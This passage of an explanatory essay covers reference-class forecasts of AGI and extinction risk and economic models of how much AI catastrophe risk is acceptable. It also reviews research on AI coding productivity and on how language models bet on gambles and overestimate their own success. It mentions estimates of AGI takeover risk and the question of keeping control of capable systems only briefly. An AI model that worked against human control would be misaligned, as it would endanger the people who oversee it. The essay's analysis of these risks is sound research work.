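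A more serious limitation is that the method doesn't account for how close researchers are to AGI. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the simple version with N = 300 gives 10 ÷ 379, or 2.6%, for the following ten years. The result is the same whether AI has barely improved since 2020 or is one step from AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. As systems improve, the same omission can make the figures too low. He intended the figures as a prior for people to update.

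### How to average, and what it does to a long shot

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied reference classes to the danger from superhuman AGI. He collected dozens of measures and averaged those within each class, giving less weight to the ones he trusted less. For three of his classes, the fifty-year estimates of extinction were:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
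|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arose | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The arithmetic mean for the species class is more than 1,200 times the mean for the known-threats class. Freitas-Groff's overall priors for AGI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concluded that the danger is not a Pascal's mugging, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above one-half.

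The type of average also matters. Suppose someone has only their lowest and highest figures and trusts both equally. The arithmetic mean is 8.3%, almost all of it from the higher figure. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.4%. If each figure is thought equally likely to be right, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean, and an expected-value maximiser should use it. The geometric mean makes more sense if the figures are rough guesses at the same number, each wrong by some factor, because one wild guess then has less influence. Switching between the two means without saying so can make a risk look twenty times larger or smaller.

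No invention in the class of threatening inventions has caused human extinction, but that record establishes little about the next one, because the estimate depends on the prior and on how one counts the inventions. With the prior Freitas-Groff used, if none of n inventions has caused extinction, the chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Counting the same history as seven broad categories would give about 6%, and counting it as eighty separate inventions would give about 0.6%.

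### The objection that no class will do

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a probability can rest on past cases, theory or personal judgement. An insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact partly from physics. For human extinction by AI, they find neither a close enough reference class nor a good enough theory, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement. They don't think a government can justify burdensome restrictions to its citizens on that basis.

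Freitas-Groff had already answered part of this in his reply to Yudkowsky. He agrees that people can choose different reference classes, but thinks some are more plausible than others and that it helps to see which one a high or low estimate requires. His own high estimates depend heavily on comparing AI with humans and humans with other animals. A critic can then challenge that comparison by pointing out, for instance, that nobody designed humans to serve the species they displaced.

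Hájek's argument supports another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Even the insurer has no unique class, so AI differs from car accidents in how much judgement the estimate needs, and they would have to say how much is too much. They could answer that an insurer learns within a year whether her classes work, while nobody gets such feedback on extinction. The lack of feedback is a stronger ground for their objection, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, and a government that treats the risk as zero because nobody can estimate it is still relying on an estimate.

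In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor group AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and expect it to spread through the economy over decades. This comparison is consistent with their objection, because history contains several such technologies whose spread people can measure, but no human extinctions.

### What forecasters' records show

The best evidence that comparison classes help comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the United States intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) describes experiments that randomly assigned some participants to a training course of about an hour, which taught them to look for comparison classes, along with other habits such as averaging several estimates. Trained forecasters were roughly 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones, and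 those who reported using comparison classes tended to do better. The experiments tested the whole course, so they don't isolate the effect of comparison classes. Most of the questions also had answers within a year, and many, such as whether a leader would lose office, had obvious precedents.

Skilled forecasters have found AI harder to predict. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, forecast threats to humanity. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared the short-term forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question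 and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Later forecasts seem to have the same bias. In 2026, the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts of faster progress have also been wrong. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed inside view. It describes month by month a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded the predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measures they could quantify was about two-thirds as fast as predicted.

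On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has also moved later. A LessWrong post in March 2023 reported that forecasters expected it in two years. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed August 2028, again about two years away. The delay may partly reflect the question's wording, which requires one system to pass several specific tests, including an old video game and a demanding form of the Turing test. Developers have little reason to build a system for that combination.

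These results don't cleanly compare the inside and outside views, because superforecasters use both and the institute did not assign anyone to a method. The forecasts also concern different things. AI can do better than expected on a mathematics exam while the automation of research takes longer than expected, because research includes tasks that no exam covers. The errors within each group are also related, so four wrong forecasts about AI progress in the same three years are weaker evidence than four unrelated errors.

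An individual's past forecasts are another possible reference class. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists dramatic predictions from different stages of Yudkowsky's career that seem overconfident to its author. The author later wrote that a second version should either drop the claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. A few bold predictions by one person make a small class, and his arguments could still be good.

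### From test scores to extinction

None of this shows who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' estimate over the experts' by a factor of only 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. It would take about 112 independent worlds, all surviving, to favour their estimate by 20 to 1.

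Ordinary scoring rules have the same difficulty with small probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If an event's true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%, her expected score is only about 0.0001 worse than if she had said 1%. A tournament would need a vast number of such questions to detect the difference. Yet in an expected-value calculation, her forecast would give the stakes a hundredth of the weight they should have.

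The institute's follow-up found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the questions that had resolved and how worried they were about extinction. So even if good short-term forecasters deserve more trust on long-term questions, trusting them more would not clearly raise or lower the estimated risk. How much the results should change someone's view of extinction risk depends mainly on their reasons for it. Someone who thought the risk was low because AI would improve slowly should now be less confident. But an AI's Olympiad medal is little evidence about whether people will keep control of capable systems, so someone who thought the risk was low for that reason has little cause to revise their estimate.

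## Two decisions about AI worked through

Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on 100 software developers. Its technology chief proposes an AI project that would cost $8 million in the first year: $1 million for coding tools and $7 million to launch extra products. The business case assumes that the tools will double the amount of software the developers ship. If the company values a 1% rise in output at 1% of what it pays its developers, doubling output is worth $20 million and the project makes a net gain of $12 million. The project breaks even if output rises by 40%.

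The business case is an inside view. The company can also build a reference class, because researchers have measured what AI tools did for developers elsewhere.

### What AI tools did for other developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while outside experts in economics predicted a 39% cut and those in machine learning 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, so a company that judged a similar pilot by asking the participants would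 have considered it a success.

AI had less to contribute because these developers knew their projects very well and the code was large and mature. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex task and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

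One software company set almost the same target as the imaginary one. In June 2025 its technology chief asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that pull requests per active developer had risen by a factor of 2.09 by the tenth month, so the bold forecast came true on the company's own measure.

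Part of that rise was a company-wide trend that AI may not explain. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they attributed a gain of about 46% to AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Both estimates are statistically uncertain, but they probably understate an effect that grows with use. The company put no limit on developers' use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

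However, a rise in pull requests can overstate the rise in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tools made 180% more commits (small batches of saved changes) but only 30% more releases. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any. They attribute this to the work of reviewing code and launching products, which people still have to do and which writing more code does little to replace.

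### A forecast for the company

To compare these results, the company can convert time savings into output per hour. If a task takes 21% less time, a developer can do 1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27 times as many tasks per hour, a gain of 27%. The table adds an estimate from *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers at a time when AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States.

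| Study | What it measured | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Real tasks in mature projects | −16% |
| *Who is using AI to code?* | Online code contributions | +3.6% |
| METR, new developers | Real tasks | +4% |
| METR, returning developers | Real tasks | +22% |
| Paradis and colleagues | One complex task | +27% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Software releases | +30% |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | +46% |

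The median gain is 22% and the mean is 17%. Only one result, a 46% gain in pull requests, is above the 40% that the project needs. In Demirer and colleagues' data, interactive coding agents raised pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%, less than a third as much. At that ratio, a 46% gain in pull requests would mean about 14% more releases.

A reference-class forecaster might therefore plan on 20% more output, worth $4 million. The full project would then lose $4 million. Buying only the tools would gain $3 million, because they pay for themselves once output rises by 5%. This assumes the tools cost $856 per developer per month, which is what the company studied by He and colleagues was spending on its main tool by April 2026, up from $42 nine months earlier. If spending rose twentyfold again, the tools would cost the imaginary company more than its developers do. IT projects have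 a record of rare but enormous overruns, so the imaginary company should cap its spending on tools. It should also budget for review, because at the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

Combining the business case with a prior based on the seven results gives a slightly higher figure. On a logarithmic scale, the results centre on a gain of 15%, with a spread of about a factor of 1.2. Tasks in the first METR trial took 1.19 ÷ 0.76 = 1.57 times as long as the developers' forecasts implied. If the business case is typically wrong by that factor, it gets a weight of 14%, and the expected gain is about 26%, worth $5.3 million. This is still too little for the full project. But a spread of 1.34 would raise the expected gain to 40%, and seven studies with different measures can't rule out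 a spread that wide.

The reference class also goes out of date quickly. For developers from METR's first trial, the estimated effect of AI went from 19% more time to 18% less within about a year. In Demirer and colleagues' study, the effect on commits grew from about 40% to 180% across successive tools, while the effect on releases grew only from 10% to 30%. Data on coding speed may therefore be obsolete after a year. Data on releases may last somewhat longer, unless AI also takes over the stages that humans still do. The gain depends on the user's experience as well as the model. He and colleagues found a gain of about 50% after three months of use and 99% after nine, on a less conservative measure than the one behind their 46% figure. The company would learn most by buying the tools, tracking its own releases and repeating the forecast every few months.

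An expected-value maximiser might object that the reference class leaves out the possibility of a breakthrough. A 5% chance that AI multiplies output by ten adds $9 million to the expected value, more than the whole project costs. But the company would have the same chance if it bought only the tools, and it could pay for the product launches once output had risen. Maximising expected value therefore favours spending the $7 million launch budget now only if waiting would lose much of the gain. Ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't change this, because 5% is far above any threshold that philosophers have proposed. On all four views, the company should start with the tools. Whichever rule it uses, the business case fails because of its estimate.

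### Faster growth against a risk of extinction

A society deciding whether to build advanced AI can't try a small amount first if the danger comes all at once. The economist Charles Jones models this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his model, AI raises economic growth but may kill everyone, and a planner maximises the expected utility of everyone who lives.

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If c is consumption relative to today's average, two utility functions that match this are

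logarithmic utility = 6 + ln c

bounded utility = 7 − 1/c

Both utility scales give a year of life today a utility of 6. On the logarithmic scale, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility has no upper limit. On the bounded scale, which economists describe as a risk aversion (γ) of 2, even infinite wealth can't raise utility above 7, so a person already at 6 has little reason to risk her life to get richer. The EA Forum post *The AI Dilemma* also works out this ceiling of 7.

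In Jones's first model, society decides how long to run an AI that adds 10% to consumption each year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. With bounded utility, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society shouldn't run the AI at all under either utility function.

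His second model has a single risk at the moment of launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. Future years count for less because Jones discounts them by 1% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which makes 2% in total. Adding up utility over all future years, with growth rate g, gives

logarithmic: 6 ÷ 0.02 + g ÷ 0.02²

bounded: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + g)

With logarithmic utility, the total is 350 at 2% growth and 550 at 10%. Launching is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 550 is more than 350, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 350/550, or 36%. (Jones reports 35%, because he uses a function very close to the logarithm.) With bounded utility the totals are 325 and 341.7, and the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. His formula also gives the limits for other growth rates:

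| Annual growth with AI | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic | Highest acceptable risk, bounded |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no gain) | 0% | 0% |
| 3% | 6.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 100% | 7.1% |

The 10% figure is Jones's assumption, and he calls it extraordinarily rapid. Growth in the United States has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes the spread of electricity and computers. Someone who puts AI in the class of general-purpose technologies might expect 3% at most. Someone who instead uses Hanson's class of past jumps in the growth rate would expect far more than 10%.

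Suppose the planner gives 10% growth a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expects no change. If the danger is the same in both cases, the acceptable risk falls to 5.4% with logarithmic utility and 0.5% with bounded utility. But Jones points out that AI seems most dangerous when it would also bring rapid growth. If AI can cause extinction only when it is powerful enough to bring 10% growth, the planner should still accept a risk of 36% or 4.9%, respectively, in that case. A sceptical forecast of what AI can do then lowers both the benefit and the danger, so it gives no reason to stop.

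### What moves the answer most

With 10% growth and logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk is 36%. Adding a ceiling on utility lowers it to 4.9%, while cutting growth to 3% instead lowers it to 6.7%. With the ceiling, faster growth matters much less and longer lives matter most. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, and it would be 26% even if AI added nothing to economic growth. Extra years keep their full value because the ceiling limits only how good each year can be.

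Giving more weight to the future increases this effect. Jones tries a much lower discount rate for an AI that immediately brings infinite consumption. With bounded utility, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life and rises to 91% if it halves the death rate. This is a reason for caution about using the model for policy, since the result depends on a medical benefit that nobody has yet observed.

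A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objects that the conclusion follows mostly from the choice of utility function, because people whose utility is bounded won't sacrifice much to gain a wonderful future or avoid a terrible one. The objection is fair, though Jones said he aimed to find out which assumptions matter, and his calculation quantifies their effects. He also acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

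Society can also pay to reduce the danger, and in 2025 Jones examined how much to spend on AI safety. If a 40-year-old's life is worth $10 million, as in his earlier paper, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $100,000 to her, or two and a half years of average consumption. Spending $1,000 per person would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point. That calculation leaves out future generations, but it still requires some evidence that the spending would work.

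### Bostrom on timing

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to make extinction risk a subject of research, reaches a much higher limit than Jones by considering only people who are already alive. In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

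(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% passes. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

The 97% compares launching now with never launching. If safety research continues, waiting makes a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk falls at a constant rate r per year, and the annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Under these assumptions the average life is longest if society launches when

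risk = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Starting from a 50% risk, this gives:

| Annual fall in risk | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 50% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |

Bostrom also finds that waiting is pointless when safety progress is slow and need not be long when it is fast. He expects the quickest progress just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In many of his models, the best choice is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that people can manage a pause badly, for example by starting it too early or driving the work to less scrupulous developers.

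A ceiling on utility would change Bostrom's answer if it applied to years of life. He allows for some diminishing value, but his utility curve has no ceiling. Applying this curve directly to lives of 40 and 1,400 years lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. He rejects a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about seventy years adds little, but accepts that this view would justify much longer delays.

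In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the narrow focus of Bostrom's paper, which leaves out future generations even though most people would care about them. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 95% chance of death for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, while Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

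Counting future people can reverse the result. Suppose that they are worth F extra years for each person now alive, and that humanity will survive unless AI destroys it. The highest acceptable risk is then 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + F), which is 12% if F is 10,000 years and 0.14% if F is a million years. With Jones's bounded utility, no change to the growth rate has an effect this large.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader predicted that people would quote the paper to support speeding up AI, although its assumptions leave out most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper's view is one component of a fuller ethical position, not the author's final judgement. Studying one component separately is a reasonable way to approach a hard question, but it means nobody should cite the 97% as an acceptable risk.

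### Is concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's mugging?

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, far above the tiny probabilities in a Pascal's mugging. These estimates may be badly wrong, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but people buy insurance against less likely events. For a government deciding whether to permit a dangerous system, the relevant probability is the chance of catastrophe if it permits the system, which is not tiny on these figures.

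One person's chance of preventing a catastrophe can be far smaller than the chance that the catastrophe happens. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the risk from 3% to 2%. On average, each has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Someone who ignores chances below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would dismiss her own contribution. If all 10,000 reasoned this way, none of them would do the work, and the risk would remain at 3%.

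Defenders of the work can point to Tarsney's comparison with voting. They also don't need astronomical numbers, because with about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

A sceptic can reply that a voter knows which candidate her vote helps, whereas someone who campaigns for a pause might bring about a badly designed one, and a safety researcher might make dangerous systems easier to sell. If she is 55% likely to reduce the risk and 45% likely to raise it by the same amount, her expected contribution falls by nine-tenths, to 800 lives. That is still a lot, but it depends on the difference between 55% and 45%, which may be just a guess, and she will probably never find out whether she was right. A prior centred on no effect would shrink her expected contribution further.

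Counting future lives can bring the argument closer to Pascal's mugging. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives. The same reduction is worth about 80 lives if only people alive today count. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction is worth ten lives, and nobody can tell such a chance from zero. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was uneasy about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally.

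Hopes for AI can take the same form. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption has infinite value, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it makes the expected utility of building AI infinite. Jones finds the implications of this function unappealing and prefers a bounded one. Concern about a 3% risk is not a Pascal's mugging, but an argument for or against AI can become one if it relies on a vast payoff to make up for a probability that nobody can estimate.

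### How the four views decide about advanced AI

A reference-class forecaster who relies on past technologies would expect growth of perhaps 3%, and with bounded utility would accept a risk of up to 1.5%. She has no comparable class of past cases from which to estimate the risk itself. If she applies the tournament's forecasts to the decision to launch, she should launch under the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and refuse under the experts' 3%.

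Combining estimates with a prior adds the chance that AI brings much faster growth and longer lives, and the chance that it is more dangerous than it seems. If the planner thinks AI would probably halve the death rate, she can accept the risk under either forecast when future generations count for little, but should reject it under both when they count for a million years per living person. In that case she may do best to delay while safety research lowers the risk, because a delay loses some lives now but preserves most of the future.

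Someone who always maximises expected value has to compare one vast payoff with another. If her utility is unbounded, a small chance of unlimited wealth favours building AI now, and a small chance of losing trillions of future lives favours waiting. If both options leave some chance of an infinite payoff, both expected values are infinite and she can't use them to rank the options. If the payoffs are finite, she can ask which option makes the largest one more likely, as the fanatic does with the mugger. That option will often be careful delay, since a civilisation that survives can still build AI later.

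Small-probability discounting gives no weight to the one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite wealth but full weight to a 0.38% or 3% risk of extinction, so it tends to favour caution in the society's decision. For an individual, the result depends on the version of discounting. Tail discounting counts her one-in-a-million contribution because extinction is already likely enough to matter. Barrett's difference-making version may not count it, in which case she could consistently support strict rules on AI as a voter and decline to give up her career for AI safety.

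## How language models choose between gambles

People now ask language models for advice on risky choices, and sometimes let the model choose. Developers don't give ordinary models an explicit rule for these choices. They train models to predict text, follow instructions and solve problems, and the way they handle risk is a by-product. Researchers have to infer the rule from a model's choices, as economists do with people. They also have to check the model's probability estimates, because a sound rule still leads to bad decisions if the estimates are wrong.

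### A low price for an infinite sum

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value. They asked each model 10 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at temperature 0.7, which makes answers more random, and took the median answer at each temperature. At temperature 0, 25 models bid a finite sum, and the median bid was $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 models did, and the median bid was $10. People also offer small sums for this game, so the models looked about as cautious as people.

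Huang and colleagues then stopped the game after 20 tosses. A player who still has no heads wins 2²⁰ dollars, or about $1 million. Each toss adds $1 to the expected value and the final prize adds another $1, for a total of $21. Most models bid exactly $21. Huang and colleagues put 25 models in this group at temperature 0 and 26 at 0.7, although their count also covers a few other possible answers, such as infinite bids.

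The shorter game can't be worth more than the full one. Both pay the same if heads comes up within 20 tosses. If it doesn't, which happens in about one game in a million, the full game pays at least twice as much. Yet many models bid more for the shorter game. At temperature 0.7, at least half of the finite bids for the full game were $10 or less, so at least 11 models must have done so.

Someone who bids $10 for the full game because extra money matters less and less to her, or because she ignores tiny probabilities, would bid no more than $10 for the shorter one. The models' low bids therefore don't show that they follow either rule. More likely, a model bids the expected value when that is an affordable amount, and otherwise gives the kind of answer people usually give. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because it gave 10, 20 and 100 as example answers, and the two medians were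 $20 and $10.

Huang and colleagues had excluded models that couldn't work out the game's expected value, so ignorance of the mathematics doesn't explain the low bids. In a further test, they asked the models to state the expected value before bidding. At both temperatures, 23 of the 28 still bid a finite sum.

### Wealth, jobs and imagining being human

Three more versions of the game changed the player's circumstances. In one, she has $10,000 and will play 100 times at the same price, so she can afford at most $100 a game. In another, she has either $100 or $10,000 and plays once. In the last, she sorts farm produce, works as a nurse or manages computer systems, jobs with average pay of about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000. The table shows how many of the 28 models gave the most extreme kind of answer:

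| Version | Extreme answer | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tosses at most | The exact expected value, $21 | 25 | 26 |
| 100 games | The most the player can afford, $100 | 15 | 13 |
| $100 or $10,000 | All or nearly all of the money | 13 | 13 |
| Three jobs | An infinite bid | 0 | 0 |

Infinite bids count as extreme in every row. About half the models would stake their whole $10,000 on the 100 games, at $100 a game. A player who does this has less than a 2% chance of winning the money back, because she almost certainly needs a prize of $8,192 or more. This is about the least cautious bid the game allows, though the same models mostly bid modestly for a single game.

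For comparison, someone with Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would pay up to about $7.80 for one game if she had $100, and about $14.20 if she had $10,000. Five models raised their bids with wealth while keeping some money back, as Huang and colleagues expect of people. Ten changed their bids too little or in the wrong direction. The jobs had even less effect, as only four models at temperature 0, and six at 0.7, raised their bids with each better-paid job.

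Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" made the models' responses slightly more human-like. Across the four versions and 28 models, the number of human-like response patterns at temperature 0 rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 of the 112 stayed in the same non-human category. Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned models usually bid less at temperature 0, but their bids mostly responded to changes in the game in a similar way to those of the untuned models.

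The human-like label is open to question. Huang and colleagues derived it from earlier research and did not put the same questions to people. To earn the label, a model had to bid less for the 20-toss game than for the full one. But a person who ignores one-in-a-million chances would sensibly bid the same for both, and so would not count as human-like. This doesn't affect the finding that models bid more for the worse game, because that is a mistake whether or not people make it too.

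### Reasoning models and conversational models

Most of those models answered without step-by-step reasoning, which seems to matter a good deal. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between two gambles. There were three pairs:

| First option | Second option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
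| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared as a choice between losses. The models fell into two groups. Leading models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose almost like someone who maximises expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, partly because Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people tend not to maximise expected payoff.

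Conversational models weren't much like people either. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42. The order of the two options strongly affected the conversational models' choices. So did wording the options as gains or losses, which affected people less. Comparisons of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning separates the reasoning group from the conversational group. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B belonged to the conversational group and the mathematical version to the reasoning group.

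Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble, which is a small reference class. The leading reasoning models mostly chose as before, though Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than the others. Conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved well away from expected value. Some change is reasonable, since 20 draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning contain no wins about 12% of the time. But a conversational model may give different advice about the same gamble depending on whether the user provides a track record or the odds.

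These results fit the $21 bids, because a model that readily calculates expected value will use it when it is finite. They don't show how a reasoning model would treat a gamble with a very low chance of winning, since every probability in the three pairs was at least 10%.

### Choices, prices and poker

In another experiment in 2026, four models (Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5) chose between two gambles and, in separate sessions, named a selling price for each. Each of the 28 pairs had a safer gamble, such as an 80% chance of $5, and a riskier one with a larger prize, such as a 20% chance of $20. The models often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, which a decision-maker with a single consistent rule would not do. Psychologists first found this pattern in people in the 1970s.

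Models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most of these disagreements, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one (38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points and 25.4 of the 30.7). Random answers would disagree half the time, but they wouldn't lean so heavily in one direction. Disagreement was rare when one gamble was better in every respect.

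A trader could exploit this pattern. Suppose a model prices the riskier gamble at $5 and the safer one at $4, but prefers the safer one when choosing between them. The trader sells it the riskier gamble for $5, swaps that for the safer one, and buys the safer one back for $4. The model ends up a dollar poorer and has neither gamble. More reasoning made this less likely but didn't prevent it.

Even so, a model can have a consistent style of play. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each model first played against copies of itself in 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 chose to bet in about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in roughly 18% to 23%. Claude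 Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between.

When the six models played one another, four kept their styles, while GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini more cautious. GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands and Gemini 8%, but these figures leave out the chips each lost in the other hands, so they don't show which model's play had the higher expected value.

Rong and colleagues then raised the larger forced bet from 10 chips to as many as 200, while players still started with 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands, Claude above all. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed. Most models also played more cautiously when they alone started with fewer chips. Rong and colleagues describe these changes as adapting to risk, but caution isn't clearly correct here. Larger forced bets make folding more expensive, because players pay them even when they fold.

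### Predicting their own success

In all these experiments except the poker, the gambles came with stated odds or a record of payoffs. A model that decides whether to take on a real task has to estimate its own chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model they tested overestimated its success rate.

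They then offered the models contracts that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. If p is the chance of success, a contract is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1 dollars

so a model that maximises expected profit should accept whenever p is above one-half. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

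The models used their estimates fairly consistently. They mostly accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it, as an expected-utility maximiser would. They were also risk-averse, needing somewhat more than an even chance of success to accept. Their decisions were poor mainly because they overestimated their chances of success, an example of the planning fallacy. Their decision rule was reasonable, and changing it would not correct the estimates.

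Overconfidence and risk aversion partly cancel each other out, as they do for the managers Kahneman and Lovallo described. Correcting a model's estimates without changing its risk aversion may make it turn down contracts worth taking.

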